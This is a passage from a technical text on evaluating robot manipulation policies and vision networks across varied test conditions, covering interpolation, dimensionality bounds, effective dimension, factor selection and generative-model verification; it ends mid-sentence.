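The newer policies handle changes in lighting well, and one of them also handles changes in starting pose well, but camera changes still greatly reduce their success rates. The benchmark turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, moves it up to twice as far away, or swings it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A success rate can fall gradually from 95% to 60% over these ranges, so the losses don't show that success changes abruptly with the camera's position.

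A tester also cannot read the slope from the benchmark's five difficulty levels, because Fei and colleagues defined them by how many of four policies had solved a variant, not by how far the camera or the arm had moved. This definition guarantees that the four policies' combined success rate falls from level to level. The benchmark also leaves out variants that all or most of the policies had solved, so its success rates are not averages over a natural range of conditions.

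Training data can affect how smoothly performance changes with conditions. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, including camera angles that differed by 5 degrees from those in the test. Success with changed cameras rose from 56% to 93%, which suggests that a 5-degree difference no longer mattered much for this policy. Success with altered starting poses, which the new data did not include, rose only from 22% to 30%. As with the one-pixel shifts, performance was steadier near conditions covered in training.

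Performance can stay flat across conditions because the system ignores what is being varied. OpenVLA-OFT lost little when the experimenters reworded its instructions, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When they changed the object it was told to pick up, success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually went for the original object. Testing many rewordings would not have revealed this failure, even though changing "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce" is a smaller edit than most of them.

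In a further experiment with 2,000 runs per setting, Fei and colleagues combined six kinds of change in pairs, and success was consistently lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict. For example, if one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 70%, multiplying them predicts 56%. This is compatible with Liao and colleagues' results on a real arm, where the separate losses roughly added up, which would leave 50% in this example. Performance that is nearly constant as each factor changes alone can therefore still fall noticeably when both change.

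### Telling roughness from noise

The usual procedure, which *DIVA* (2026) also follows, is to run each of the 10,030 variants once. One run per variant is enough to estimate average performance. With 1,599 camera variants, the standard error is little more than 1 percentage point. But if the system succeeds on one variant and fails on a very similar one, we can't tell whether its success rates on the two differ or the outcomes differed by chance.

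Repeated runs can separate the two. Let the success rates under two neighbouring conditions be $a$ and $b$. One run from each gives different results with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Two runs under the same condition differ with probability $2a(1-a)$ or $2b(1-b)$, which average $a(1-a)+b(1-b)$. Subtracting this average leaves

$$a(1-b)+b(1-a)-a(1-a)-b(1-b)=(a-b)^2 .$$

If the success rates at two conditions are 0.9 and 0.6, two runs from different conditions disagree 42% of the time, and two runs from the same condition disagree 33% of the time on average. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 0.3 gap between the success rates. A tester who makes this comparison for many random pairs of conditions at the planned spacing can estimate how much the success rate typically changes from one test point to the next. A small change is some evidence that interpolation works at that spacing, though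 all the pairs can still miss a rare, narrow band of conditions where performance differs.

### A detector tested between known conditions

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, tested interpolation more directly. They took a fixed network that finds people in photographs and degraded the photographs with blur, noise, fog and similar effects at continuously adjustable strengths. For 307 conditions, they measured and stored the detector's accuracy curves, which show how correct detections and false alarms change with the confidence threshold. They then estimated the curves for new conditions in two ways. A lookup combined the stored curves, giving more weight to conditions that seemed similar, and a second network, the decoder, predicted the curves directly.

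Of the 142 new conditions in the first round, 60 lay between stored strengths of a single effect and 82 combined two effects. The two methods were almost equal overall, but the lookup did better between stored strengths and the decoder did better on combinations. The team recorded this pattern as a prediction and tested it on another 710 new conditions without retraining either method. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and measured curves in the second round.

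| New conditions | Number | Lookup | Decoder | Same average curve for every condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between stored strengths | 60 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.160 |
| Two effects combined | 650 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.211 |

For strengths between the stored ones, the lookup was more accurate than the decoder in 98% of cases. Its error was about a quarter of the error from ignoring the condition, so neighbouring conditions were clearly informative. For combinations, the errors were about twice as large. The decoder did better overall there because it made fewer large errors, although it was more accurate than the lookup for only 46% of combinations. Its advantage tended to grow with distance from the nearest stored condition, but the relationship was weak.

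The design favours smooth curves, partly because each curve is an average over 1,200 photographs, so sudden changes on single photographs largely cancel. In a preliminary check, the random variation in a curve fell from 0.024 with 200 photographs to 0.009 with 1,200, close to the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of ordinary noise. The team also left out three effects, two because increasing their strength did not make the photographs steadily less like the originals, and one because its settings did not increase steadily.

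Both methods also received an unlabelled photograph taken under the new condition, which helped them recognise the type and strength of the effect. A tester who interpolates from only a description of the condition would not have this help. But part of the methods' error may come from misjudging the condition in the photograph rather than from irregular changes in the detector's performance across conditions.

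The lookup reduced error much more when the stored conditions were closely spaced. In the second round, the team stored ten strengths for each effect, and the lookup removed about three quarters of the error that came from using the same average curve everywhere. In an earlier experiment, the team stored curves only for levels 3 and 5 on a five-point scale and estimated level 4. The lookup's error was then 0.080, compared with 0.128 for the average curve, a reduction of less than half. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because they used somewhat different effects.

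## How the number of test points grows with dimension

If performance changes slowly and the tester knows the Lipschitz constant, a handful of test points can guarantee a small error in the estimated average when there is only one factor. The same guarantee takes billions of points when there are ten factors, even if the constant is the same. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

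### The Lipschitz bound with several factors

Put each of the $d$ factors on a scale from 0 to 1, with all conditions equally likely, and measure the distance between two conditions by their largest difference in any one factor. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in this distance, moving every factor by 0.1 at once changes the success rate by at most $0.1L$. For a product grid with $m$ midpoints per factor, and so $n=m^d$ points, the largest possible error of the plain mean is

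$$L\cdot\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\cdot n^{-1/d}.$$

Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012) report in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* that Sukharev proved no other $n$ points guarantee a smaller error. Novak gives the same formula and credits it to a 1971 paper by Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin.

As in one dimension, the bound is $L$ times the average distance from a condition to its nearest test point. The cell around each grid point reaches $h=1/(2m)$ from its centre in every direction. The share of the cell within distance $t$ of the centre is $(t/h)^d$, which makes the average distance $h\,d/(d+1)$. For other sets of points, the conditions within distance $t$ of a test point fill a volume of at most $n(2t)^d$, so the average distance is at least

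$$\int_0^{n^{-1/d}/2}\big(1-n(2t)^d\big)\,dt=\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

For $L=1$ and an error of at most 0.05, $m$ must be at least $10d/(d+1)$, so the grid needs 5 points with one factor, $8^3=512$ with three and $10^{10}$ with ten. At one minute per test, 512 tests take about eight and a half hours and $10^{10}$ take about 19,000 years. Abandoning the grid would not help much, because the lower bound for ten factors is still 3.9 billion points. Halving the error takes twice as many points with one factor and 1,024 times as many with ten.

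These figures hold even though the slopes must be gentle. Because $L$ limits the effect of moving all ten factors together, their slopes can add up to at most 1 at any condition, an average of at most 0.1 each.

### Whether more smoothness helps

A tester might assume that the success rate has no sharp bends as well as no steep slopes. For such functions, which Bakhvalov studied in 1959, the smallest error that a tester can guarantee with $n$ points and $d$ factors is proportional to $n^{-k/d}$ if all partial derivatives up to order $k$ lie between −1 and 1. With ten factors, one more decimal place of accuracy takes $10^{10}$ times as many points for $k=1$, $10^5$ times as many for $k=2$, and ten times as many for $k=10$.

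The midpoint rule reduces the number of test points needed when there are a moderate number of factors. *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (Novak, 2023) gives its largest error with one factor and $m$ points as $1/(24m^2)$ when the second derivative is at most 1. On a grid with $m$ points per factor, the errors from $d$ factors add up to at most $d/(24m^2)$. The table shows how many grid points guarantee an error of at most 0.05.

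| Factors | Lipschitz constant of 1 | Second derivatives of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 512 | 8 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 59,049 |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | about $10^{14}$ |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | $10^{100}$ |

The Lipschitz constant limits all the factors jointly, while the bounds on the second derivatives limit each one separately, so the two assumptions are not directly comparable. With a hundred factors, the separate errors add up to a total large enough that the smoother class also needs ten values per factor.

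Bakhvalov's rate does not settle whether a cleverer rule could avoid this growth. It describes what happens when the number of factors is fixed and the error shrinks, and it contains unknown constants that depend on $d$ and $k$. For $k\ge2$, the question remained open until 2012, when Hinrichs and colleagues proved that the number of points is at least

$$c_k\,(1-\varepsilon)\,d^{\,d/(2k+3)} .$$

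This grows faster than exponentially in $d$, however large $k$ is, but the constant $c_k$ is so small that the theorem isn't useful for a hundred factors. For $k=2$, the main argument applies only above about $10^{54}$ dimensions, and the theorem holds below that only because the constant is so small.

*Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces* (2016) later sharpened the result. According to Novak's summary, the required number of points is of the order $(c_k d/\varepsilon)^{d/k}$, and ordinary grids come close to achieving it. For $k=2$ he also gives a lower bound without unknown constants. At an error of 0.1, this bound requires at least $3\times10^{11}$ points for a hundred factors, but for ten factors it is below one point and therefore uninformative.

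### Building a function that defeats every test

The proof of the 2012 theorem constructs a function that is 0 at every test point and 1 almost everywhere else. It uses ordinary straight-line distance and a number $\delta$ that sets the steepest permitted slope, $1/(\delta\sqrt d)$. With a hundred factors and $\delta=1/25$, that slope is 2.5. The construction has five steps:

1. Take any $n$ test points. Let $f_0$ be 0 within a distance of 0.4 from each of them, rise steadily beyond that, and reach 1 at a distance of 0.8.
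2. Smooth the corners at 0.4 and 0.8 by replacing each value of $f_0$ with its average over a small ball around that condition. This operation is a convolution. Each round adds one continuous derivative and cannot make the function steeper.
3. Choose the radii of the averaging balls so that they add up to 0.4. The smoothed function is then still 0 at the test points, and it equals 1 at every condition more than 1.2 away from all of them.
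4. Compare volumes. In a hundred dimensions, a ball of radius 1.2 has a volume of about $2\times10^{-32}$, while the whole range of conditions has a volume of 1. Unless $n$ is enormous, the balls around the test points cover almost nothing, and the function's average is close to 1.
5. Put a minus sign in front of the function. As with the fooling functions in one dimension, both versions give the same scores, so for one of them the error is at least as large as the function's average.

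The ball in the fourth step has a tiny volume, even though it is wider than the range of any single factor, because a condition lies inside it only if its hundred squared differences from the test point add up to less than 1.44. Even when the test point is at the centre of the range, they typically add up to more than 8.

For $d\ge2$, the theorem turns this volume estimate into a minimum number of points:

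$$n\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\big(\delta\sqrt{18e\pi}\big)^{-d}.$$

For an error of 0.1, this is $0.9\times0.496^{-100}$, or about $2.6\times10^{30}$. The functions here take values from −1 to 1, and converting them to success rates between 0 and 1 halves both the slope and the error. A robot whose average success rate can't be estimated accurately from the tests would then succeed half the time at every tested condition, and either always or never at almost all the others.

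The slope limit in this example is less strict than it sounds. In a hundred dimensions, opposite corners of the range are 10 units apart, but the function can go from 0 to 1 within 0.4 units. The limits on bending are also loose, since with two rounds of averaging the theorem allows the slope to change by up to 125 per unit of distance.

*The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2013) shows how flat a function must be to avoid exponential growth in the number of test points. When only the slope is limited, this requires the Lipschitz constant to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of factors $d$ increases. A single test at the centre then suffices once $d$ is large enough, because the typical distance from the centre is only about $0.29\sqrt d$. The growth is also no longer exponential if the derivatives of every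 order, in every direction, are at most 1. The paper leaves open whether it is enough to limit the partial derivatives, which measure change along one factor at a time.

Choosing each test based on earlier scores does not help here, for the same reason as in one dimension. The scores are all 0, so we can work out the tester's points in advance and place the balls around them. More generally, Smolyak and Bakhvalov proved that adaptive choice cannot improve a deterministic guarantee if the class is convex and symmetric, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members and the negative of each. But Novak reports that Heinrich recently showed that adaptive choice helps randomized methods a lot for some of these classes.

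### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold for every function in a class, and it uses a different bad function for each set of test points. A robot has only one performance function, and nobody designed it around the tester's grid. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time under every condition, testing one condition is enough to get the right average, but the tester can't prove that the average is right from the scores and smoothness limits alone. Novak comments that these classes seem too big, or the demand for a worst-case guarantee too strong.

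The lower bounds also apply only to deterministic methods. If the tester draws the points at random after the robot is finished, a function can be 0 at all of them only by luck. For scores between −1 and 1, Novak bounds the typical error of random sampling by $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, so 100 random tests achieve a typical error of 0.1 or less, while the deterministic guarantee needed $10^{30}$ tests for an error of 0.1. Mathé found that dividing the sum of the scores by $n+\sqrt n$ instead of $n$ reduces the largest typical error to $1/(1+\sqrt n)$, the best possible, so 81 tests are enough to reach 0.1. An unlucky draw can give a larger error, but Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error with a stated confidence, and that bound doesn't depend on the dimension either.

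In high dimensions, methods that exploit smoothness hardly improve on plain random sampling, whose error is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ test points. Bakhvalov showed that for functions of $d$ factors with bounded derivatives up to order $k$, the best randomized methods have an error proportional to $n^{-1/2-k/d}$. For $k=1$, the exponent is −0.83 with three factors and −0.51 with a hundred.

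### Main effects and interactions

The usual defence of chosen points in high dimensions is that many functions of a hundred variables behave like sums of functions of one or two. To make this precise, statisticians split the performance function into parts:

$$f(x)=\mu+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

The main effect $f_j$ is the average score with factor $j$ held at $x_j$, minus the overall average $\mu$. The interaction $f_{jk}$ is the average score with factors $j$ and $k$ held fixed, minus $\mu$ and the two main effects. Interactions among more factors are defined the same way. If the factors vary independently, these effects are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

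For the robot whose success rate is $(1-x^2)(1-y^2)(1-z^2)$, the three main effects account for 82.4% of the variance, the three pairwise interactions for 16.5%, and the interaction of all three factors for 1.1%. The effective dimension is the smallest number $d$ for which effects involving at most $d$ factors account for a set share of the variance, commonly 99%. It is 3 for this robot, because main effects and pairwise interactions account for only 98.9%. With a threshold of 95%, it would be 2. In another version of the definition, the factors are put in order, and the effective dimension is the number of leading factors needed to account for nearly all the variance.

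Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, prefer the mean dimension, which is easier to determine. It is the average group size, weighted by variance, and equals 1.19 for this robot.

If the factors do not interact at all, the number of tests need not grow with dimension. Suppose that ten factors have only main effects and $L$ is again 1. The tester can set all ten factors to 0.1 in the first test, all to 0.3 in the next, and so on up to 0.9. Each factor then takes the values of a five-point midpoint rule, and the errors add up to at most 0.05. Guaranteeing the same accuracy would take $10^{10}$ tests if the factors could interact.

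The same five tests would miss every failure of a robot that fails whenever one factor is high and another is low, because they never combine a high value with a low one. Low-discrepancy points handle such cases better, since they are also spread evenly over each pair or other small group of factors. Their error is small if these small groups account for most of the variation in $f$ and the corresponding parts of $f$ are regular enough.

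### A bond with 360 dimensions

The best-known evidence for this defence comes from finance. A collateralized mortgage obligation is a bond that divides the payments from a pool of home loans among several classes of investors. Its value is an average over the possible paths of interest rates, with one variable for each month of a 30-year loan. In 1992, a group at Columbia University began testing low-discrepancy points on one of these bonds, supplied by Goldman Sachs. The financial industry had long believed that random sampling was the right method.

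In *Faster Valuation of Financial Derivatives*, Paskov and Traub (1995) compared Sobol points, Halton points, plain random sampling, and a version of random sampling that pairs each draw with its mirror image on ten integrals with up to 360 dimensions. Sobol points always did best, even with rather few points. Paskov and Traub stress that they used their own improved generator, so the result may not hold for every published Sobol routine. They tested a single bond and computed its value by formula, without the noise of a robot trial.

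The standard error bound could not have predicted this success, because its factor of $(\log n)^{360}$ makes it too large to be useful. In *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen introduced the concept of effective dimension to explain the success. They believed that the bond's value depended mostly on a few variables or small groups of variables. One reason may be discounting, which makes payments in distant months count for less.

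A method called the Brownian bridge can lower the effective dimension. It draws the end of the interest-rate path first, then the middle, then the points halfway between, instead of drawing the monthly changes in order. The first few numbers fix the path's broad shape, and the rest add detail. *Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods in Financial Engineering* reports that this often works very well but performs badly for some financial products. The effective dimension therefore depends on how one describes the conditions as well as on the function.

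A function can have a low effective dimension even when many variables matter. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) examines the distance of a random point from the origin. Every coordinate contributes equally to this distance, but its mean dimension is very close to 1 because the coordinates hardly interact.

### Giving each factor a weight

Weighted function classes turn the idea that some factors matter less into a guarantee. In the version that Sloan and Woźniakowski introduced, each factor $j$ has a weight $\gamma_j$. With a single factor, the class contains every function with

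$$\left(\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx\right)^2+\frac1\gamma\int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx\le1 .$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the function can change by at most 0.1 over the whole range. The weight of an interaction is the product of its factors' weights, so two factors with weights of 0.01 have an interaction weight of 0.0001.

Sloan and Woźniakowski proved that if the weights have a finite sum, the number of points needed for a given error has a limit that does not depend on the number of factors. According to Novak, later work showed that no deterministic rule can achieve this if the sum is infinite. The proof averages the squared worst-case error over all possible sets of $n$ points. For the class above, this average is

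$$\frac1n\left[\prod_{j=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{\gamma_j}{6}\right)-1\right].$$

At least one set of points must do as well as the average. With weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the bracket never exceeds 0.298, so some set of 120 points guarantees an error of at most 0.05 for any number of factors. If a hundred factors all have a weight of 1, the same argument requires about 2 billion points. This argument proves that good points exist but doesn't show how to find them. Mathematicians have since developed ways to construct them.

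Someone has to choose the weights before testing, and the guarantee fails if a factor with a small weight matters a lot. Ranking the factors is unnecessary for functions that equal zero wherever any factor is at its maximum and have a Hardy–Krause variation of at most 1, such as the multiplied success rate. For these functions, the required number of points grows only in proportion to the dimension.

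### Thresholds raise the effective dimension

Whether a robot's score declines gradually or drops suddenly affects the mean dimension considerably. Hoyt and Owen studied functions of a weighted sum of $d$ normally distributed inputs. If the score is a Lipschitz function of that sum, the mean dimension is at most $(C/\sigma)^2$ for any $d$, where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score, but it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$ if the score jumps.

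Suppose a robot's aiming error is the sum of 100 independent disturbances of equal size, and the robot succeeds whenever the sum is below its average. The mean dimension is then 9, and with 10,000 disturbances it is 90. If the success rate instead falls gradually, following the cumulative normal curve, $C^2$ is 0.159 and $\sigma^2$ is 1/12, so the mean dimension is at most 1.9 for any number of disturbances. Averaging over incidental differences between grasps can produce such a gradual curve. Chosen points may then work well for estimating the success rate, even though each individual outcome depends on a threshold.

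### Whether a few tests can establish low effective dimension

Estimating the mean dimension does not require estimating every interaction separately. It equals

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-f(x^{(j)}))^2\big],$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the condition $x$ with a new random value for factor $j$ only. A tester can draw $N$ starting conditions and, from each, change one factor at a time, which takes $N(d+1)$ runs. With 100 starting conditions, that is 400 runs for three factors and 1,100 for ten. A tester with ten factors would therefore spend more runs on checking the assumption than the 738 random tests that estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

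Noise makes the estimated mean dimension too high, because the formula attributes every difference between two grasps to the changed factor. For the robot with the multiplied success rate, a tester who treated single successes and failures as exact scores would get a mean dimension of about 2.4 instead of 1.19. The tester can repeat runs to measure the noise and subtract it, as in the comparison of neighbouring conditions, but this increases the total number of runs.

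The method is practical for a neural network that takes little computation to run. Hoyt and Owen applied it to a classifier that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The inputs to its final layer, one for each digit, had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. A mean dimension of 2 implies that groups of 100 or more pixels account for at most about 1% of the variance. But the decomposition requires independent inputs, and pixels drawn independently don't form ordinary handwriting. The figures also describe the final layer's inputs, not whether the network's answer is correct. Correctness can change suddenly when one of those inputs overtakes another, which could raise the mean dimension.

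Testing whether a function is low-dimensional can be impossible when the function may be rough. In *Is your function low-dimensional?*, De, Mossel and Neeman (2018) considered noise-free systems that either succeed or fail. They proved that no procedure can test, in general, whether the outcome depends on only $k$ weighted sums of the inputs. If success and failure alternate in extremely thin stripes as one such sum increases, the outcome depends only on that sum, but to a tester with a finite number of runs it looks like a series of coin tosses. *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions* (2020) notes that this can happen with only two inputs.

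The property becomes testable if one limits the surface area of the boundary between success and failure, which rules out very thin stripes. The number of tests then grows only polynomially with $k$, the surface area and the required precision, and does not depend on the number of inputs. A moderate number of tests can therefore establish low dimension if the tester already has reason to assume a limit on the surface area.

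A tester without such grounds can still try randomized low-discrepancy points at little risk. Hoyt and Owen describe scrambling, an alternative to random shifts. It keeps the variance of the estimate within a constant multiple of the variance from random sampling. If small groups of factors account for nearly all the variation and their effects are smooth, the typical error can fall almost as fast as $n^{-3/2}$. For a score that jumps along a general boundary, the known rate is close to $n^{-0.6}$ with three factors and $n^{-0.5025}$ with a hundred, and the latter is practically the same as the rate for random sampling.

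## Describing high-dimensional inputs by a few factors

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. A grid with just two values for each number would have $2^{150{,}528}$ points, and nearly all of them would look like static. Testers therefore describe an image by a few factors, such as table height, light and camera angle, and leave out everything else, such as the grain of the table or the dust on the lens. The average they calculate can still be exactly right, provided that whatever they leave out varies during the tests as it does in use.

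### Averaging over what the factors leave out

Split a condition $x$ into the factors $z$ and the remainder $r$, which contains everything that the factors do not describe. The average score given the factors is

$$g(z)=\int f(z,r)\,p(r\mid z)\,dr ,$$

where $p(r\mid z)$ describes how often each remainder occurs in use when the factors equal $z$. Averaging this over the factors gives

$$\int g(z)\,p(z)\,dz=\iint f(z,r)\,p(r\mid z)\,p(z)\,dr\,dz=\mu ,$$

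because $p(r\mid z)\,p(z)$ is the deployment density of the whole condition. The identity holds for any choice of factors, even useless ones. It does not require a low effective dimension.

The example with five conditions can be described using table height as the only factor. The robot meets the high table in condition C, with probability 0.20, and in condition E, with probability 0.05, so its average success rate with the high table is (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10)/0.25 = 0.66. With the standard table it is 0.887. Weighting these rates by 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.83, the same average as before, although the calculation no longer includes light or camera angle.

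The remainder has to follow $p(r\mid z)$, not just $p(r)$. If dim light is more common at high tables, it must also be more common in the tests at high tables.

### Testing in one light

Suppose table height, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is uniformly distributed, and at every height the light is bright 60% of the time and dim 40%. At height $z$, the robot succeeds with probability $0.95-0.1z$ in bright light and $0.65-0.5z$ in dim light. Averaged over height, the success probabilities are 0.90 in bright light and 0.40 in dim light, so the average performance is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70.

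| Light during the tests | Estimate after very many grasps |
|---|---|
| Always bright | 0.90 |
| Always dim | 0.40 |
| Bright in half of the tests | 0.65 |
| Bright in 60% of the tests | 0.70 |

A tester who always works in bright light estimates an average of 0.90 whether they test two well-chosen heights or a thousand. Testing 738 random heights gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.95, which is correct for bright light, but the average in use is 0.70.

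The biased estimate looks more precise. The standard error for 100 grasps at random heights is 0.030 with the light fixed, compared with 0.046 when the light varies as it does in use. Fixing the light at its average level doesn't generally remove the bias. For the robot with success rate $1-x^2$, the success rate at the average light level of 0.5 is 0.75, but the average performance is 0.67.

The tester can draw one light at random for each grasp instead of trying every light at every height. The light then acts as additional noise. In this example, choosing the heights well saves hardly any grasps, because height accounts for less than 3% of the variance of a single result. The light accounts for about 30%, so including it as a factor would save far more.

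Liao and colleagues kept the lighting constant, so their results apply to that lighting. How much this matters in practice depends on the robot. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a small robot arm, with ten runs per policy at an average of 519 lux and ten more at 45 lux. No policy gained or lost more than one success between the two light levels. The explanation given in the title is that the camera can even out the brightness of its images. With so few runs, the interval for a single policy still extends about 40 percentage points either way. The evidence from the four policies together is stronger, with a 2.4% probability that their average success rate fell by 20 points or more.

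### Lists written by hand

Most testers take their factors from a list someone has written. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, divide the changes a robot may encounter into visual, semantic and behavioural ones. They object that each research group tests different kinds of change in settings that others struggle to reproduce. A shared list makes results comparable, but it can still omit an important factor.

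Intuition is a poor guide to which factors belong on the list. In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Table height mattered least of the three factors in the experiment by Liao and colleagues, but they had trained their policy at 1 and 3 inches above a reference level and tested only one new height, 2 inches. A factor's importance depends on the policy's training as well as on the workplace.

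Majumdar and colleagues tried to predict the effect of twelve hand-picked changes without running the robot under them. Their method, RoboART, has four steps:

1. Take photographs from the start of ordinary runs and have an image-editing model change one thing in each, such as the colour of the table.
2. Have a second model compare four versions of each edit with the instruction, and keep the best one or none.
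3. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each lies from those of ordinary training images.
4. Count an image as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold, and predict a success rate of one minus the share of abnormal images. The threshold is set so that the prediction is right for ordinary conditions.

For two policies, the predictions differed from the measured success rates by 0.10 and 0.19 on average. Each measured rate came from a little over 20 runs, so noise alone could produce an average difference of up to about 0.09. The first policy's error may therefore be mostly noise, but the second's is too large for that.

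Each edit changes one factor and leaves everything else as it was in the laboratory, which had fixed lighting and a pink table background. The twelve predictions therefore do not give an average for a workplace where several factors change together. The edits are also imperfect, since changing the light in a photograph does not move the shadows, and an object added to two camera views may have a different shape in each.

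Further training can change which factors matter. The team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. After training on these, the first policy succeeded two to seven times as often as before in those conditions, and two to five times as often under light and background colours that the new data did not include.

A tester can check whether a list leaves out an important factor by repeating grasps at the same listed settings, both on the same day and on different days. Suppose that two grasps on the same day end differently 32% of the time, and two on different days 40% of the time. By the formula for neighbouring conditions, the difference of 0.08 is the average squared gap between the success rates on two days, so the typical gap is about 0.28. A factor missing from the list therefore changes from day to day and strongly affects the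 robot. The check cannot detect a missing factor that stays the same throughout the tests.

### Letting test results choose the factors

Another approach is to record many candidate factors and keep those that best predict failures. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, did this for a network that detects pedestrians in street photographs. They wanted to predict its performance in places with a different mix of conditions, without labelling any photographs from there. Their prediction is

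$$\hat\mu_{\text{new}}=\sum_z p_{\text{new}}(z)\,\hat g(z),$$

where $\hat g(z)$ is the average score in the test set when the factors equal $z$, and $p_{\text{new}}(z)$ is how often those factors occur in the new place.

This is the averaging identity with new weights, and it assumes that the average score given the factors is the same in both places. Suppose that in dim light the robot succeeds in 80% of grasps from matte tables and 30% from glossy ones. If 10% of the tables in the test warehouse are glossy, its success rate in dim light is 75%. In a second warehouse where half the tables are glossy, it is 55%. A tester who recorded only the light in the test warehouse would predict 75% in dim light for both.

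O'Brien and colleagues call their small set of factors a context subspace. They select the factors one at a time using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In each round, they score every remaining factor by its mutual information with detection failures minus its mutual information with the factors already chosen, then add the factor with the highest score. The subtraction keeps them from choosing both brightness and time of day, for example, when one largely determines the other.

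To decide how many factors to keep, they repeatedly split the test set into random halves and used one half to predict the average in the other. Three factors worked best, with an average error of 0.63 percentage points:

- The brightness of the image, in ten levels.
- Whether the pedestrian was in the road.
- Whether the scene was a city street, a residential area or a highway.

These make 60 combinations. Adding more factors would make the stability assumption more plausible, because the factors would describe more of each input, but it would also leave more combinations untested. The test set contained only 484 pedestrians in the road, or about 16 for each of the 30 combinations that apply to them. Adding the time of day, with three levels, would reduce the average to about five.

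Comparing random halves of the data is a weak test of the stability assumption, because both halves come from the same cities and cameras. If the detections were independent, even the mean of one half, without any factors, would predict the mean of the other to within about 0.7 points on average. Predicting performance for cities or cameras left out of the fitting would be a harder test.

The main experiment used 10,000 photographs from a large American driving collection to predict performance on subsets of another 70,000 from the same collection. The subsets separated day from night and small groups of pedestrians from large ones. The network's actual detection rate varied from 47% to 87%. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for pedestrians outside the road and 2 to 5 for those in it. All the predictions for pedestrians in the road were too low, partly because the team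 assumed that the network would miss everyone in an untested combination. The prediction for large groups in the road at night could be compared with only one photograph.

The errors were around 10 points on two collections from other cameras and places. The prediction was too low for the collection recorded in North America and Europe and too high for the one recorded in Germany, so no single correction would have fixed both. O'Brien and colleagues had expected such errors because the test set could not reflect a change of camera. Mutual information cannot identify such a factor, since a variable that never changes in the test set carries no information about failures there.

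### Generating images from a few variables

A generative model can turn a few numbers into a complete image, including details that a list of factors leaves out. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used one to study a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables, which are random numbers meant to cover other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear.

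The generator produced images of 8 by 16 grey pixels, which the steering network took as input. Connecting the two networks made one network with four inputs instead of 128. The team divided the two aircraft variables into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering commands in each cell over all permitted values of the latent variables. They could then guarantee that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would reach an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

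The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. To judge how well these cover the real ones, the team measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 equals the change of one pixel from white to black. Recall is the share of training images whose distance is below a chosen limit. The measure correctly gave a worse result for a second generator, which had learned to produce only views between the dashes.

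High recall on the training images is not evidence of coverage beyond the scenes they show. All 10,000 images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of one runway. The team left other weather and times of day to later work. Measuring recall on images from another runway would test whether the coverage extends to it.

Coverage is enough for a guarantee about every image, but estimating an average also requires the generator to match how often each kind of image occurs. Suppose glare appears in 30% of real images, and the robot succeeds 20% of the time with glare and 90% without it, for an average of 69%. If the generator produces glare in only 3% of its images, a tester who samples from it will estimate 88%, even though the generator can reproduce every real image perfectly.

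A more direct test compares the system's performance on real and generated images with the same factor values. Katz and colleagues found that the steering network's errors were distributed similarly on simulator and generated images, and that the aircraft followed similar paths with both kinds of image from nine starting positions.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state the assumption about the remainder explicitly. Let $h(s,\omega)$ be the real image in state $s$ and surroundings $\omega$, and let $G(s,v)$ be the generated image with latent variables $v$. They assume that

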